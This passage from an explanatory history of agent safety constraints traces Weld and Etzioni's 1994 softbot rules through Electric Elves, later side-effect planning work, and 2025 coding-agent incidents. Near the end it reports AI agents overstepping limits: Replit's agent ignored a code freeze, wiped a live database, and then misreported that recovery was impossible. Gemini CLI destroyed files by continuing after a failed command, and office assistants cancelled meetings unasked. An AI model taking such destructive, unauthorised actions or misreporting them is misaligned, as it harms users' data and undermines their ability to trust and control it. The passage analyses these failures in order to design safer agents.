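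In the first phase, the planner ignores tidiness and finds a safe plan for the user's goal. In this example, the plan is to uncompress the mail file and search it. In the second phase, the planner uses `violation` to compare the effects of each action in that plan with the restore constraints. `uncompress` makes "the mail file is compressed" false. Because the file was compressed at the start, the planner adds restoring that condition as a *cleanup goal* and achieves it with the `compress` command. The final plan is to uncompress the file, search it and recompress it.

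If the file had been uncompressed at the start, the planner would not have added a goal. If an action affects a whole class of objects, the planner adds a cleanup goal for each object it has to restore.

Cleanup can also make a mess. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore runs the same test on every action it adds in phase two. It can plan to sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall.

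### Which comes first

Dont-disturb always overrides the user's goal, and the goal always overrides restore. The softbot will therefore refuse to free disk space if the only way is to destroy protected files, but it will carry out a request even if it has to leave a file uncompressed. This order seems right for small messes, since few people would want an assistant to refuse an urgent search because it could not recompress a file.

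The person who writes the constraints has to decide which changes are minor enough to leave to restore, which does not limit what happens in the middle of a plan. A file that is briefly readable to everyone may be harmless in one office and a serious breach in another. The language manual by Ghallab and colleagues reuses the backup rule but requires it to hold only at the end, so a plan could delete a file and later archive it again from another copy.

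The formal definition of restore is also narrower than Weld and Etzioni's explanation of it. The definition allows a mess only if the goal itself logically requires one, but they also want to allow a mess when the only available way to achieve the goal happens to cause it. Their algorithm follows the explanation. If the planner runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal, tries the next one, and keeps the plan for the user's order. The resulting plan carries out the order but doesn't meet the formal definition of restore.

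### When cleanup fails

Because phase one ignores tidiness, it can choose a plan that makes phase two fail even when a tidy plan exists. This happens when two actions would each achieve the goal safely, but the planner picks the one that makes a mess nothing can clean up. Weld and Etzioni could have let the planner go back and revise its choice, but it might then have to search every way of achieving the original goal.

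They expected this to happen rarely, for two reasons. Most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people design these environments to be easy to tidy. For example, `compress` has `uncompress`, and a kitchen has a dishwasher. They also conjectured that a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. If both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

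Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they had investigated, such as searching old mail files and recompressing them. Because they had not implemented the idea, those cases are better evidence that it is workable than that failures are rare. It is reasonable to assume that compression can be reversed, but the softbot also sent mail, which it could not take back.

Even a correct cleanup plan works only if the agent finishes it. On a real network, a command may fail after `uncompress` has run but before `compress` does. The planner may also search forever for a way to achieve an impossible cleanup goal, so a working softbot would need to limit the time it spends on cleanup.

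### Thrift and vigilance

Etzioni and Weld call agents that respect these two constraints *safe* and *tidy*. They also wanted the softbot to be *thrifty*, limiting its use of valuable resources, and *vigilant*, blocking human actions that have unintended consequences.

Neither constraint can keep an agent from wasting resources, because some use is legitimate and the agent can't put back what it has used up. Weld and Etzioni note that making an omelet requires breaking some eggs, and the difficulty is deciding how many. They suggested a constraint called *min-consume*, which would make the agent use as little of a resource as possible. But to find the plan that uses the least, the agent might have to examine every plan. They had rejected utility functions for the same reason, and they left the problem to future work on managing resources. A fixed limit, such as fifty printed pages, would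 avoid the search for a minimum, but somebody would have to choose the number.

Vigilance corresponds to the part of the First Law about harm through inaction. Computers already had a simple form of it in messages such as "Do you really want to delete all your files?" Weld and Etzioni considered adding an argument to both constraints that specifies whose behavior they cover. With *self*, the agent polices only its own actions. With *Sam*, it also cleans up after Sam and tries to prevent Sam's violations, and with *everyone*, it does this for all users.

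They found several problems with this proposal. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might recompress a file Sam has just uncompressed to read. It also can't easily tell when Sam has finished working. And they suspected users would find a vigilant agent extremely annoying.

Incomplete information makes vigilance harder still. An agent can always satisfy dont-disturb by doing nothing, but doing nothing may violate a duty to prevent harm. An agent that can't see everything might turn down useful work and spend all its time running commands like `ls` and `finger` to check whether someone was about to do something dangerous.

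## How the agent and its safety rules have held up

The general-purpose softbot remained a research prototype. The group kept improving the softbot's planner and eventually described hundreds of Unix and Internet commands for it, but the programs the group released to the public were much narrower.

### Narrower tools

MetaCrawler, released in 1995, sent a query to several search engines at once and merged the results into one list. Ahoy!, released a year later, searched only for people's home pages. In the group's own test, Ahoy! ranked the right page first for 74 percent of queries, compared with 23 percent for the search engine AltaVista. ShopBot compared prices across online shops.

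One reason for the change was the amount of hand-coding a general agent needed. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld noted in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (1997) that existing agents, including the 1994 softbot, relied on a hand-coded interface to Internet services. Programmers could feasibly write one for `finger` and `netfind`, but the Web had far too many sites. HTML, the language of Web pages, was little help because it specifies how information looks, not what it means.

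ShopBot therefore learned each shop's format. It followed links from the home page until it found search forms. It searched for a made-up product, such as "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", to learn what the shop's "not found" page looked like, and then searched for popular products. It assumed that any page unlike the "not found" page contained product descriptions, and that the shop used one consistent format for them, with each description starting on a new line. It kept the form that gave the best results. Comparing prices afterwards took no planning, because the program only had to fill in the saved forms, extract the prices and sort them.

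This made ShopBot less general. An expert still had to describe each new kind of product, ShopBot had to relearn a shop whenever the shop redesigned its pages, and it couldn't handle requests such as sending budget memos to Mitchell. But because it only filled in search forms and read the results, there was almost nothing it could destroy, and the group could release it without solving the problems described in *The First Law of Robotics*.

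Both tools became commercial products. After MetaCrawler's popularity made it expensive to maintain, the university licensed it to a local company, Go2Net. ShopBot led to Jango, a shopping service from Netbot, a company that Etzioni and Weld helped found. The Web portal Excite bought Netbot in 1997.

Some researchers had preferred small agents from the start. Kautz, Selman and colleagues presented *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents* at the same 1994 conference as Weld and Etzioni's safety paper. A visit by Etzioni to Bell Labs had prompted their project, but they deliberately chose a chore before an architecture. Their "visitorbot" arranged meetings for visitors to the laboratory. It did not use a planner, but collected people's preferred times and passed the scheduling problem to a commercial mathematics package.

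Most of the difficulties involved people and e-mail. Small typing errors in the forms often stopped the first version from working, and automatic vacation replies could also disrupt it. Everyone except the visitor's host objected to using it, because it only made their lives harder. Menus with buttons removed nearly all the communication errors.

Kautz and colleagues at Bell Labs also ran into a small version of the safety problem. Some proposed agents would have searched a user's mail and deleted the messages meant for the agent, and users generally objected. The group instead gave each user's agent its own mail address, so it had no reason to touch the user's mail. Weld and Etzioni would have written a constraint to protect the mail. A separate address requires no definition of harm, but it suits an agent with one known task. The softbot needed broad access because nobody knew in advance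 what its user would ask.

The case for small agents was stronger on the Web of the 1990s. General assistants returned with language models, and Etzioni was involved again as a founder of Vercept, a Seattle company whose agent operated ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought Vercept in February 2026. Such an agent doesn't need a schema for every command, but it must interpret the screen, and in 1993 Etzioni had counted noisy sensors among the problems a softbot's designer could skip.

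### A reply from an office

In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), Pynadath and Tambe cited the 1994 paper's "call to arms" and responded to it directly. They wanted agents to obey safety constraints even when nobody could predict an action's exact effects, and they had a working system to try this on.

The Electric Elves system began running around the clock at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute in June 2000. Each user had a software assistant called Friday. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was late, bid for presentation slots and ordered lunch.

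The first version learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday acted anyway. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, list four of the resulting failures:

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from a few examples.
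- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

A dont-disturb constraint could have prevented the cancellations, if someone had thought to protect those meetings. The 50 delays are harder to prevent this way, because each was harmless on its own and the damage came from having so many.

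The group replaced the learned rules with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of every outcome and a numerical reward. A program can use the model to compute a *policy*, which gives the action with the best expected result in each state. Friday's model of a single meeting had 2,800 states. The reward accounted for colleagues kept waiting, the nuisance of interrupting the user and the disruption of moving the meeting. A fourth delay carried an infinite penalty.

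The reward is a utility function, the approach that Weld and Etzioni had rejected because it required too much computation. It is feasible with 2,800 states, but a file system has vastly more, so this success doesn't refute their objection for an agent like the softbot.

Users still wanted firm guarantees, so Pynadath and Tambe added constraints that override the reward. A user can forbid a state, forbid an action in a state, require the agent to reach a state eventually, or require an action. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. If *s* is the current state, *f* a forbidden state and *P* the policy, the constraint means:

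> Pr(the agent ever reaches *f* from *s* by following *P*) = 0

To enforce this, the algorithm gives each state three values instead of one: whether a violation is possible from there, which requirements the agent is certain to meet, and the expected reward. It compares actions by these values, in that order. Suppose a meeting is due at 11:45 and the user has forbidden noon. Delaying it by 15 minutes leads to a forbidden state, so the algorithm rejects that action no matter how much reward it offers. If every action in a state is forbidden, the state becomes forbidden too, as does any earlier action that might lead to it.

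Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition exactly when the algorithm has not marked its starting state as forbidden. The proof applies only to the model, so if the designers left out something that can happen, such as another person moving the meeting to noon, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Weld and Etzioni's planner likewise depended on complete action schemas.

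Dont-disturb ignores violations that already exist when the order arrives, whereas the theorem for the constraints gives no guarantee for an agent that starts in a forbidden state. Requirements also bring back a problem Weld and Etzioni had avoided, since an agent can break a requirement by doing nothing, and two requirements can be impossible to meet together.

Zero probability is also a very strict standard, since a one-in-a-million chance of moving a meeting to noon rules out an action just as a certainty would. If every available action carries some risk, the ordering no longer helps the agent choose the safest one, because it ignores how likely each violation is.

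The office trial supports the MDP better than it supports the constraints. About ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. None of the four failures recurred after the group introduced the MDP. Scerri and colleagues attribute this to the penalties in the reward function, such as the large one for a wrong cancellation. The users included the system's own designers, who could adjust those penalties to suit themselves. The evidence for the constraints is the proof and a smaller experiment, in which ten rules collected from the users shortened the time needed to find the best policy. Weld and Etzioni had feared that safety rules might force a planner into a much longer search, but in this small model the rules reduced the number of options to examine.

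### Who has to define the harm

Weld and Etzioni relied on a person to write down each condition worth protecting. Three more recent planning methods divide that work differently. They resemble the 1994 constraints in some ways, but that alone doesn't mean they were derived from them.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2022) still relies on a person to write the safety rules. An *avoid condition* is a formula that must be false throughout the plan. The paper's methods speed up the search by detecting early when a state leads unavoidably to the forbidden condition. An avoid condition is simpler than dont-disturb but stricter. For example, if the avoid condition is "some file has no copy on tape" and one file lacks a copy at the start, no plan is acceptable, not even one that begins by making the copy. The 1994 backup rule would let the agent start work on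 such a disk.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the planner a larger role in avoiding harm. One version looks for a plan that achieves the goal while changing as little else as possible. Nobody has to list what is valuable, but a simple count treats all changes as equal, so losing a thesis may count no more than leaving a temporary file behind. Another version counts the goals that the plan would make impossible for other agents. This is closer to what people usually mean by harm, and it would count the loss of the thesis if its author still needed it. But somebody has to tell the planner who the other agents are, what they may want and what they can do.

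In the example of a truck that leaks oil, counting side effects lowers the plan's score from 3 to 1. The planner reduces the harm as far as it can and then goes ahead with the plan. If a dont-disturb constraint prohibited the remaining harm, the planner would have to refuse the order.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption*, a paper by Pozanco and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, weighs the number of changes a plan makes against the plan's cost. In its truck example, one plan makes six changes, and another makes four but requires more driving. A person has to decide how much importance to give each factor. The method has much the same purpose as restore, but restore doesn't consider how much work the cleanup takes. The softbot would recompress an enormous mail file after every search, even if the user planned to search it again a minute later.

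All of these methods except the simple avoid condition involve searching for a *best* plan, which Weld and Etzioni had wanted to escape. Planners have become much better at this since 1994, so the computational objection is weaker now. The other difficulty remains, because a planner can't count a change that its action descriptions omit.

Etzioni later proposed rules of a different kind. According to Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*, the first of his three rules in the *New York Times* was that an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator. That leaves legislatures and courts to define harm. It may give the operator a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't give the agent a test to run before it deletes a file.

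### Deletions by language-model agents

A language-model agent writes its commands directly. Its training text includes many descriptions of `rm` and `mv`, and it can usually explain what they do. But it has no complete set of action schemas, so a procedure like Weld and Etzioni's `violation` has nothing to compare with a rule. Two incidents from July 2025 show how much this matters.

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

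Lemkin had already given the agent a rule in English that was stricter than most dont-disturb constraints. The rule failed because the only protection was the agent's choice to follow it. A planner of the 1994 type would have checked the command before running it, but only against the effects listed in the command's schema. According to the agent's own account, the command was `npm run db:push`, which runs a script defined by the project and changes a database's structure to match the code. Its effects depend on the project and on the current state of the database, so a schema that listed the effect as "updates the database structure" would not have revealed the danger.

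The choice of rule also matters. The 1994 backup rule, adapted to a database, would require every record to be either in the database or in a backup. It would have permitted the deletion, since a usable backup existed. Lemkin needed a rule that protected the live records themselves, like the softbot's *hands-off* goals.

The other incident involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. The agent moved one file after another to the same missing destination, and each file overwrote the one before it.

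A dont-disturb rule protecting the files could have prevented this if the schema for moving files had listed overwriting as a possible effect. The planner would then have had to ensure that the destination folder existed. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent's information was correct, and this agent believed that the folder existed, so their planner would have approved every move. Rodney's practice of backtracking when a command failed was the more relevant protection here.

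Developers now test for this kind of damage. OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) evaluates whether the model avoids destructive actions. The model did better than its predecessor but did not pass every test. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Such training can cover commands that nobody has written a schema for. It makes destructive actions less frequent but does not rule them out, as dont-disturb was meant to do.

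### Prompts, backups and undo

The safeguards around present-day agents do some of the work of the 1994 repairs without action schemas.

With a permission prompt, the user decides whether to refuse a command. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have refused only as a last resort, but a typical prompt appears for certain kinds of command regardless of the state of the files, so most of the commands it interrupts are harmless. People who have approved many harmless commands in a row are likely to approve the next one without reading it. A prompt also helps only if the user can foresee what the command will do, and many users would have approved `npm run db:push`.

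Limiting what the agent can reach avoids this problem. After Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This is essentially the Bell Labs solution of giving the agent its own mailbox, and it has the same drawback, since someone will eventually want the agent to change the live database.

Backups correspond to *evade*, which added a subgoal of archiving a file before deleting it. A nightly backup is weaker because it misses the day's work. A snapshot taken just before each risky command is better than *evade* in one respect. It protects everything it covers even if nobody knows what the command will do, so it can compensate for a missing schema. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots, and the user has to know they exist, which Lemkin's agent got wrong.

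Undo is the nearest equivalent of *restore*, but it is cruder. The softbot's planner would have reversed only the side effects and kept the result the user asked for. Rolling a project back to an earlier snapshot removes both, along with anything the user has changed since. Undo can also miss some of the agent's changes. The checkpoints in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reverse changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not those made by shell commands, so they won't bring back a file that the agent deleted with `rm`. Restoring a snapshot also can't recall a confidential memo that the agent has already emailed to the wrong person.
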